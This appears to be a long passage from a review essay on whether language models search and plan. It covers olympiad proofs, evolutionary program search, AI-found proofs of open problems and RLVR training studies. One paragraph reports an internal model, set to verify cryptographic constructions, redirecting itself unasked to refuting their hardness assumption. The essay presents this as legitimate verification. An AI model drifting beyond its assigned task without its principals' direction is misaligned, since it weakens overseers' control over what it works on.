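The other informative result comes from Anthropic, which tested its model Claude Opus 5 on the same contest without any tools or outer program. Each solution, including the model's reasoning, had to fit within 256,000 tokens. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem, and a panel of three other models judged all 24 to be correct. Human experts marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified beforehand, and gave all six full marks. One solution had run out of tokens and needed another attempt at a lower effort setting. Apart from that retry, Anthropic did not select among attempts,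 so choosing a lucky solution from many cannot explain the score.

Nemotron used 5.6 million tokens to find its proof for the easiest of its four full-mark problems, about 22 times the token limit for one of Opus 5's solutions. The problem that took longest used 227 million, about 890 times that limit. As with Leela and AlphaZero in chess, a better network replaced a lot of explicit search.

The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) found the same pattern across five models whose training data predated the 2026 problems. It ran each model in its company's own coding agent and in a different outer program, AutoFyn. AutoFyn raised GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 to 32.0, but it added only 2 points for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 solved everything under both programs. None of the weaker models solved problem 3, in 18 attempts. A better outer search therefore helped weaker models most, but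 it could not help when the model never produced the idea a problem needed.

### Whether the chain does the tree's work

AlphaProof used a program to choose which proof step to try next and Lean to check the result. Nemotron also used a program to choose which proofs to revise, but models judged the proofs in words. Opus 5 had neither a program to make such choices nor a separate checker. If these problems require search, Opus 5 must have searched within its chain of thought or its internal computation.

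That condition is claim 1 itself, so the score cannot confirm it. The result supports claim 1 if the model uses its chain of thought to propose approaches, judge them and drop the bad ones, but counts against it if the model writes down one line of argument that is usually right. The model had room for a search, since 256,000 tokens is roughly the length of two novels and an olympiad proof fills a few pages. But a long chain might also consist of routine calculation, or of checking a proof that the model found almost immediately.

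The result bears more directly on Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction that even a system with a huge store of proof patterns would need an outer framework, like AlphaZero's, to direct its search. Olympiad problems turned out not to need one, but he was talking about problems like the abc conjecture, which is far harder than any olympiad problem. Aarhus University noted in 2026 that the strongest systems for research mathematics typically put an outer program around a general language model.

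Claim 3, about managed search, also gains some support, again only if Opus 5 did search. AlphaProof allocated its effort by formulas that its designers had fixed, but nobody told Opus 5 how long to pursue an approach or when to abandon it. It would therefore have managed any search itself, within a fixed limit on length.

A sceptic can object that olympiad problems are a poor test of planning. The genre is well known, models have trained on thousands of similar solved problems, and the proofs are short, so a system might recognise the right trick and write it down without searching. AlphaProof's proof of one 2020 IMO problem supports the objection, because it has only two main steps, a standard inequality and a call to an automatic procedure that finishes the algebra.

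The 2026 problems did not exist when the models in the AutoFyn comparison were trained, so those models could not have memorised the solutions. The techniques may still have been familiar, but they are familiar to human medallists too. In a LessWrong discussion, *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one commenter expected that medallists had typically read dozens of olympiad books, and another described an acquaintance from the physics olympiads as "a mobile library" of past problems. People with this preparation still have to work out which technique applies, and often try several that don't work.

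A short proof can also be very hard to find. Suppose a proof has ten steps, with six plausible options at each. That gives 6^10, or about 60 million, sequences, and a solver that chose at random would almost never find the right one. But if a trained model gives the correct option a probability of 80% at every step, it will get all ten right in about 11% of attempts, and two dozen attempts would give it a better than 90% chance of finding the proof. At 99% per step, a single attempt succeeds about 90% of the time, with no search. The proof is the same length in all three cases, but the amount of search needed depends on how good the model's guesses are. The objection is right that a gold medal does not show how much a model searched, but short solutions can still require search.

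## Algorithm discovery and the solution of open problems

Claim 2 concerns results that nobody has found yet, unlike the olympiad problems, which people had solved before models were tested on them. Yudkowsky argued from the history of the Rubik's Cube that a system must invent its own methods and write its own code to beat the best human solutions. Language models began to beat published results in 2023, at first inside search programs that people had written around them. By late 2026, general models were settling famous open problems with much less help.

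### Evolving programs

Google DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can pick from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). People wrote a program that builds such a set one point at a time, except for the function that decides which point to try next. A language model wrote many versions of that function. The best version produced a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, compared with the previous record of 496.

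AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, lets the model rewrite much larger programs. It runs in a loop:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a starting program, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from a database and asks a language model to change them.
3. It runs the changed programs, and the evaluator scores them.
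4. It adds the best correct ones to the database and goes back to step 2.

If AlphaEvolve kept only the top-scoring programs, its database would soon fill up with near copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to prevent this. AlphaEvolve can run several populations separately, or it can keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. A mediocre program with an unusual idea may then survive long enough for later changes to improve it.

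This is search in the ordinary sense, and people wrote the part that selects candidates. The model supplies the changes, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls mutations. It could do this without predicting which changes will score well, although a model that predicts well should waste fewer attempts.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The textbook method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications.

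A method with R multiplications is a solution to the equations

Σ_r u_r(i) · v_r(j) · w_r(k) = T(i, j, k), with r running from 1 to R

for all i, j and k from 1 to 16. Here u_r(i) is the weight of entry i of the first matrix in product r, v_r(j) does the same for the second matrix, and w_r(k) is how much product r contributes to entry k of the answer. T is 1 if the textbook formula for entry k contains entry i times entry j, and 0 otherwise. With R = 48 there are 2,304 unknown weights and 4,096 equations.

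Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, started it with an ordinary numerical optimiser, a program that begins with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error. The language model repeatedly rewrote this optimiser rather than guessing the weights itself. The evaluator ran each version from many random starts and scored it by how few multiplications it needed for an exact solution. This resembles Yudkowsky's account of the Cube quite closely, in that the model wrote a program, which then found the answer on many computers.

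The gain is modest. Applied recursively to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the new method takes about 255 million multiplications, compared with about 282 million for Strassen's. For large matrices the work grows roughly as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81. Theorists already had methods with exponents below 2.372, though these are faster only for impractically large matrices. In 2022, an earlier Google DeepMind program modelled on AlphaZero had found a method for 4 × 4 matrices that takes 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2.

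Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. It did worse on matrix multiplication when the model was given the original starting program every time instead of the best programs so far, and when it used only a small language model. So selecting the best programs and the quality of the model's proposals both matter. But the model doesn't have to be Google's, since *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system with a similar loop, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

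*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues, describes a much larger trial, in which they gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. In some cases it found a pattern in small examples and turned it into a formula that works for every size. It did badly on a number-theory problem about approximating the primes, where it could not use the problem's structure even after experts gave it hints.

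People did more of the work than AlphaEvolve's loop suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes them spending many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would guide it to valid solutions. An expert who keeps changing the scoring rules after looking at the results is also selecting by outcome.

### Training the model during the search

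AlphaEvolve's language model stays the same however good the database becomes. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a method that trains a language model on the problem while it searches for a solution. The method runs for about 50 steps of 512 attempts each, and after each step, reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Ordinary RLVR aims for a good average score across many problems, but TTT-Discover needs only one excellent solution to one problem, so its training favours the most promising attempts. A run costs a few hundred dollars.

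One target was a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size. For each k, count the pairs, with one number from each set, that differ by k. The problem is to make the largest of these counts as small as possible. For very large n, this becomes a search for a function h on the interval from 0 to 2, with values between 0 and 1 and total area 1, that minimises

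C = max over k of ∫ h(x) (1 − h(x + k)) dx

A constant h of one half gives C = 0.5. The best published value was about 0.38092, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876.

*CURIO* (2026), a successor to TTT-Discover, describes a setup for such problems in which the prompt contains the exact scoring program, so "the only uncertainty is the search", as with the Rubik's Cube.

The same problem gives a rough idea of how much the model and the selection each contribute. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 with a 120-billion-parameter model and 0.380932 with an 8-billion-parameter model, which just misses the earlier record. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter model with only 384 attempts, and its standard version of the training reached about 0.3821. The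 setups differ in other ways, but it seems that a small model with a lot of selection can get most of the way to the record and that a better model can beat it.

Training during the search doesn't always help. In a code generation test with 320 total attempts, *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that one or two training steps were best and further steps made the model worse. The paper suggests that the right amount of training depends on how often attempts earn a useful score.

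Like AlphaProof, systems such as TTT-Discover pass the structural test for planning, but most of the planning happens in the loop that people wrote. The language model could also be a planner, but it wouldn't have to be one to produce these results.

### A refutation that began as a cryptography task

AlphaEvolve's evolutionary loop needs a score for every attempt. It doesn't fit most open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, because no simple program can measure how close a failed proof came to working. But general models began solving such problems in 2026.

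One result concerns two standard problems: 3SUM, which is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), which is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps. Theorists had long assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) proved the assumption false, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the steps, before allowing for hidden constants that the paper calls enormous. The result matters to theory but probably won't speed up anyone's software.

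Earlier researchers had shown how to convert both problems into a related question, which is the one the algorithm works on. It concerns a network with two large groups of N points each and a small group of D points between them. The task is to take certain pairs of points, one from each large group, and count the points in the small group that connect to both. With N²/√D such pairs, checking them one by one takes about N²√D steps. Fast matrix multiplication takes slightly more than N² steps, because it computes the count for every possible pair, including those the task doesn't require.

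The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps when D is small enough. It starts from a 1982 method by Don Coppersmith that breaks a matrix product into a tree of smaller products, and it skips every branch that leads only to unwanted counts. This would save too little with most multiplication methods, but Coppersmith's uses an identity found by Arnold Schönhage. The proof shows that with this identity the wanted counts share most of their branches, so computing a limited number of branches is enough to get them all.

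Every major ingredient was more than 40 years old except the conversions, which specialists knew well. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. The model found an identity that works and a way to bound the number of branches.

According to their account, an Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to study open problems in cryptography. One task was to verify and improve some constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard on average. That problem is to find a group of points in a network whose connections sum to zero. The model instead developed an algorithm that solves the problem faster than the textbook method, first for average cases and then for all cases. The session used 16 million output tokens "with no human input". Anthropic gave the algorithm to the two researchers in September 2026. They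 simplified it, replaced the model's conversion with known ones and extended the results. An internal Anthropic model later proved the main theorems in Lean.

Attacking the assumption behind a cryptographic construction is a normal way to verify the construction, so doing this did not mean the model had abandoned its task. But nobody told the model to attack this assumption, or to go on from average cases to all cases. That is some evidence for claim 3, since the model seems to have redirected its own work towards a more promising result.

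The token count is also relevant to claim 1. Sixteen million tokens is more than 60 times the limit for each of Opus 5's olympiad solutions. A model that recognised the answer at once would not need that many, even to check it carefully. But the account does not describe how the session was organised, which ideas the model dropped, or whether a separate program ran several attempts at once, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the selecting the model did itself.

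### A spanning tree and the Riemann hypothesis

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. A randomised algorithm could find one in time proportional to the size of the network. The best deterministic algorithm, which uses no randomness, was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network that could exist. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives a deterministic algorithm without that factor.

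The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that this had been a huge open problem for decades and that his wife had spent about two years on it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as saying that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers then verified, simplified and clarified the proof. Their statement gives the effort settings they used but not the number of attempts. The finished paper would look the same whether the model succeeded in its only attempt or in one of a thousand. If there were many attempts, the people who read them and picked the good one were doing the evaluator's job.

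The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on November 20, 2026, involved much more human direction. The 1859 hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line, which gives the tightest possible bound on the error in estimating how many primes lie below a given number. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof while working with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine article that describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. The same article contrasts this with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

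Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, since written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checkers had accepted it. People still don't understand the argument well. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright.

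The hypothesis is the most famous of these results, but it is weaker evidence for claim 2 than the other two. Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", and outsiders cannot yet separate his ideas from Claude's. An expert who spends months choosing what to pursue next does much of the planning. In the 3SUM case, the human contribution before the discovery was choosing the topic.

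### Whether the methods were new

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which is sceptical of large claims about AI, points out that a proof can settle a famous conjecture through a new idea, a powerful extension of known methods, or computation that was previously out of reach. Claim 2 needs a new idea or a powerful extension of known methods. TTT-Discover's improvement to the Erdős bound looks like computation, because people had already lowered the bound by numerical optimisation and TTT-Discover lowered it by about a further 0.01%.

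OpenAI's October release included a model's proof that five colours are too few to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey had proved that four are too few, by finding a set of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured with four. OpenAI's model proved that if a colouring with five colours existed, so would one with a certain regularity, and then that no such regular colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied regular colourings before, but nobody had used them to prove something about all colourings. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, assumed at first that the model had searched cleverly for a larger set of points. He concluded that searching had reached its limits and that the model had found the new approach the problem needed.

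The same release contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. She says that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and calls the paper horribly written. A strange construction that an expert would not have thought of is hard to explain as a copy of the training data.

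Some proofs rely more on familiar tools. On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson thinks the two proofs look similar. Both seem to him to compress a computation in a way that is far from obvious and then finish with diagonalisation, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, the blogger vzocca goes through another AI-found proof and argues that every technique in it already existed.

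That last objection sets the bar too high, because human research also mostly combines existing techniques. Schönhage's identity and Coppersmith's method existed long before 2026, but the researchers who knew them best did not see that together they would refute the 3SUM hypothesis. Yudkowsky asked for "original computer science research", and a referee would judge the 3SUM algorithm original.

Selection is a more serious problem for inferring how the models work. OpenAI released 722 preprints from an internal model. According to *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), the company had withdrawn at least three and corrected twelve by mid-October, and about 42% had Lean versions. The release does not include the number of problems the model failed to solve. With enough problems, even a modest success rate would produce hundreds of results, so the total does not measure how well the model chooses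 its approaches.

### Inventing methods without much freedom to act

The models have done what Yudkowsky described in 2012. They produced original algorithms in a field where experts had been stuck for decades, and AlphaEvolve's model wrote the program that found the 48-multiplication method. The strict claim that a system *must* do this to beat people is false, because TTT-Discover improved the Erdős bound with better optimisation of a known kind, and even its 8-billion-parameter version nearly equalled the record. The claim is better supported where more computation of the same kind had stopped helping, as with the colouring of the plane.

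TTT-Discover changes its model's parameters during a search, as AlphaProof did, but a fixed training program makes the changes and the model does not control them. AlphaEvolve's model is even more restricted, because it can only return text, which another program may then run and score. An inventive system can therefore remain a tool, with people choosing the problems and deciding what to do with the answers.

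Some systems have more control over their own work. In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic reports that it found a new result about the Riemann zeta function along the way, offered to write a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes a coordinator session and sixty launches. The coordinator did part of the job that human-written code does in AlphaEvolve, so this setup is closer to the self-managing search that Bostrom had in mind. Claude wrote the account from the run logs, and no person edited it, so it is better evidence of what the coordinator did than of why.

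## What training experiments show about where the search comes from

Frontier laboratories disclose little about how they trained the models that solved olympiad and open problems, so we can't tell from those results where the ability came from. Outside researchers can retrain small open models, change one thing at a time and measure the effect. Most of their experiments address whether RLVR teaches a model to search for answers by their outcomes or only makes it use methods from its pretraining text more often. Researchers call the second possibility sharpening, because it concentrates probability on answers the base model could already produce.

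### Giving the base model more attempts

If RLVR only sharpens the base model, the base model should solve the same problems as the trained model when it gets enough attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

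Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and training makes the model much better at A and slightly worse at B.

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 3% | 16.5% | 97.6% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model scores almost three times as high with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, the base model nearly always solves both problems, while the trained model never solves B. If the trained model's chance of solving B had stayed at 3%, pass@100 would not have changed.

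*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern in real models. Yue, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems. Over 450 steps, pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On problems kept out of training, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Base models also overtook their RLVR versions at large k in tests of models with up to 32 billion parameters, and in tests on programming and problems with images.

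The base and RLVR models mostly solved the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems when it had many attempts. An RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one set of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

With hundreds of attempts, a model can also guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it rarely got right. Of the six they could judge, five had at least one sound chain of thought, but one of the correct responses they print contains two arithmetic errors. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924, which is 100 too low, then makes a second total 100 too low, and the errors cancel. In the same response, the model first calculates that a negative number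 of residents own something, then writes that there must be an error and tries a different approach. The base model had no reinforcement learning, so this kind of recovery can come from pretraining.

These results are good evidence that RLVR often reinforces abilities a model already has, but weaker evidence on claim 1, that hard problems require search. Before training, a model could need many attempts to solve a problem, and a checker to pick out the right one. After training, its first attempt was often right because training had already done some of that selection, much as self-play did for Leela's chess network.

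### Sampling differently, without any training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the effect of RLVR from a base model without changing its parameters. They sampled responses in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability of producing the whole response x and α = 4. This made likely responses much more likely.

The method uses the probabilities of whole responses, so it can favor a different first step than picking likelier tokens at each step would. Suppose first step A leads to one response with probability 0.4, and first step B leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling chooses B 60% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04, or 0.12, so A becomes more likely. Squaring only the probabilities of the first step gives A 0.16 and B 0.36, so B remains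 more likely. Karan and Du describe sampling whole responses this way as having an implicit bias towards planning, because the choice of a step depends on how good its individual continuations are.

Nobody can list every possible response, so their program approximates the result. It picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to its likelihood. It does this ten times for each block of 192 tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models on mathematics with RLVR. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks.

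| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| Likelier tokens at each step | 69.0% | 51.2% | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Likelier whole responses | 74.8% | 57.3% | 50.8% | 73.2% |
| RLVR on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 40.6% | 13.4% |

For the Qwen model on mathematics, sampling whole responses recovered 25 of the 29 points that RLVR added, using about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The program had no information about whether an answer was correct. It was still a search, since it generated candidates and kept some, but it selected them by likelihood, using a procedure that people had written. The result gives some support to Claim 1, because comparing candidates helped, but none to Claim 3, that a strong solver directs its own search.

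Karan and Du cite work by Shao and colleagues in which some model families improved even when trained with random rewards. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so they cannot teach a model which methods work, and the improvement must have drawn on something the model could already do. Part of the improvement may come from how the model presents its answers. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted a response as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the reference answer. This lenient rule raised the base model's scores on every benchmark they used. They concluded that the gains from short RLVR runs come partly from learning to present answers in the expected form.

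### Problems the base model never solved

Chen and colleagues also offered a different explanation for the falling pass@256. If a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, its chance of success is probably around 1/8, so it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't meaningfully raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model produces, which may make it fail on other problems.

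They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Over the whole run, however, it stopped being able to solve a larger number, so the gains did not show in the overall score.

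In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Under the group-relative method described earlier, the model would learn nothing from these problems. They gave each failure a reward of −1, which pushed the model away from what it had just tried. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. So RLVR can sometimes make new problems solvable, even without a successful attempt to reinforce.

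The size of this effect is uncertain. Their final method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, it stayed within half a point of the base model. A problem the base model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems on rare occasions.

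Longer training may give a model strategies it did not already have. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says that the model stopped improving or began to get worse after thousands of steps, so the company tried more attempts per problem.

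Help from a stronger model can also improve a model's reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes giving a model guidance from a teacher on problems at the edge of its ability, then using reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Yue and colleagues had earlier found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every k they tried. In both cases, though, the new methods came from the teacher, so neither result shows that a model can discover them by trial and error.

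By the second half of 2026, the dispute had narrowed to how often and under what conditions RLVR adds something new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that sharpening is safest when correct answers are already common and can damage performance on problems a model solves only occasionally. Studies of model internals still support both sides. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, although most such features were already in the base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that RLVR changes which answers a model gives without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be right, since they concern different parts of the computation.

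### Combining skills

A model could also gain a new ability by combining two old ones. In *OMEGA*, a 2025 study of mathematical generalisation, models learned separate skills well, often scoring above 69%, but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. The models' accuracy was near zero in most settings on problems that required a new strategy.

Results are better when the training problems require combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58.5% to 78.4%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than practice on the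 separate skills improves combined tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether a model must have seen skills combined before reinforcement learning starts. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result from chains of arithmetic problems. When the model was first fine-tuned on two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately.

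Success on these chained problems is little evidence of search, because the prompt fixes the order of the steps and the model never has to choose between approaches. Countdown is a better test, because the player has to decide which numbers to combine. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown and sorted the solutions by the shape of the expression. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers, using shapes that had not appeared in training. Copying memorised solutions could not produce this result, though a general learned rule might.

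The models still struggled with expressions whose complicated part is on the right, such as 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4), the solution to the 24 puzzle discussed earlier. A model that writes this expression from left to right has to write the 6 before it works out the divisor, which may explain the difficulty. A planner that compared finished expressions would not have this trouble, so this suggests that the models do not plan very far ahead before they start writing.

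### Four habits

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why the same reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

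They looked for four habits in the models' text:

- checking an intermediate result
- backtracking from an approach that has failed
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a few Countdown examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Llama matched or beat Qwen.

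When Gandhi and colleagues used only examples that had the habits but wrong answers, Llama did just as well as with correct ones. When they used empty chains of thought, or chains padded with filler to the same length, it stayed at about 30% to 35%, so room for a longer answer did not help by itself. Llama therefore needed to start out with behaviour that reinforcement learning could select.

The habits can also come from ordinary text. The researchers took mathematical web pages, selected those that displayed the habits, rewrote them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Reinforcement learning then brought it up to Qwen's level. Training on the same amount of mathematical text with few signs of the habits produced little improvement.

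These results support the view that the ingredients of search come from human writing, but reinforcement learning also changed which ones the model used and how. When the examples contained all four habits, training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. At first, Qwen checked its work with remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it reached the target. That change would be less likely if the model were only imitating the style of human reasoning.

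For Countdown, this is fairly direct evidence for claim 1, since success depended on trying candidates and rejecting those that missed the target. It is weaker evidence for claim 3, because training selected for habits that work on average in this game, and the study did not test whether the model chose between them based on how promising its current approach was.

### Whether the written reasoning does the work

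Written search matters only if the answer depends on it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this dependence by cutting a chain of thought short and making the model answer at once. If the model gives its final answer the same probability after a few words as after the whole chain, the rest of the chain had little effect on the answer. Their score averages the difference between the two probabilities over every possible cut, so a score near zero means that cutting the chain makes almost no difference.

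Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. The score fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. A second measure was whether another model, GPT-4o-mini, could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. That measure fell on 17 kinds of puzzle.

A low score could also mean that a model does all the necessary work at the start of its chain and then keeps writing. Yu and colleagues therefore also trained models to answer immediately, with no reasoning. On the puzzles where both measures had ended low, these models did about as well as the ones trained to reason, and on average 5 percentage points better. On the other puzzles, the models trained to reason were ahead by 18 points. The reasoning was thus unnecessary on some puzzles but clearly useful on others. Countdown was among the puzzles where the answer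 came to depend more on the reasoning during training, which fits the results of Gandhi and colleagues.

Most of the puzzles with unused reasoning involved operations such as rotating a matrix or counting the ones in a binary number. A model can improve at these without writing a search, so these puzzles count against claim 1 only if they are hard, and for most solvers they are not. Small changes to training can also make the written reasoning affect the answer more. On eight of these puzzles, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, the score after reinforcement learning rose from about 0.05 to about 0.4, and accuracy improved too. Adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer also raised the score, without lowering accuracy.

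Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, built the dependence into the system. One model, the planner, writes only the reasoning. A second model, which training does not change, reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the answer. The planner's reward is

R = 0.5 · V + 0.5 · Q · (p_with − p_without)

Here V is 1 if the answer passes the check, and Q is a separate model's rating of the reasoning, from 0 to 1. The last term is how much more often the second model succeeds with the reasoning than without it. If it succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts alone and 6 of 8 with the planner's reasoning, and Q is 0.8, the reward for a passing answer is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.7.

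Compared with rewarding only passing answers, this raised average accuracy on programming tests from 52.3% to 54.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 32.5% to 34.5% for Llama3.1-8B, and from 65.9% to 68.3% for Qwen3-4B. The reasoning must contain something useful, since a different model did better after reading it. But that could be a hint or a partial solution, which the planner could have written without comparing alternatives. The experiment therefore shows that written plans can guide a solver, which claim 1 requires, but not that the planner found them by search.

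### Longer chains and larger models

RLVR also enables a model to use much longer chains of thought well, and this may be its most important effect. On the charts OpenAI published with o1, letting the model think for about 100 times as long raises its accuracy on the AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raises it only from about 33% to 66%. In one comparison between a reasoning model and its base model, training improved the results somewhat when the chains were kept the same length, but making the chains about 30 times as long improved them much more.

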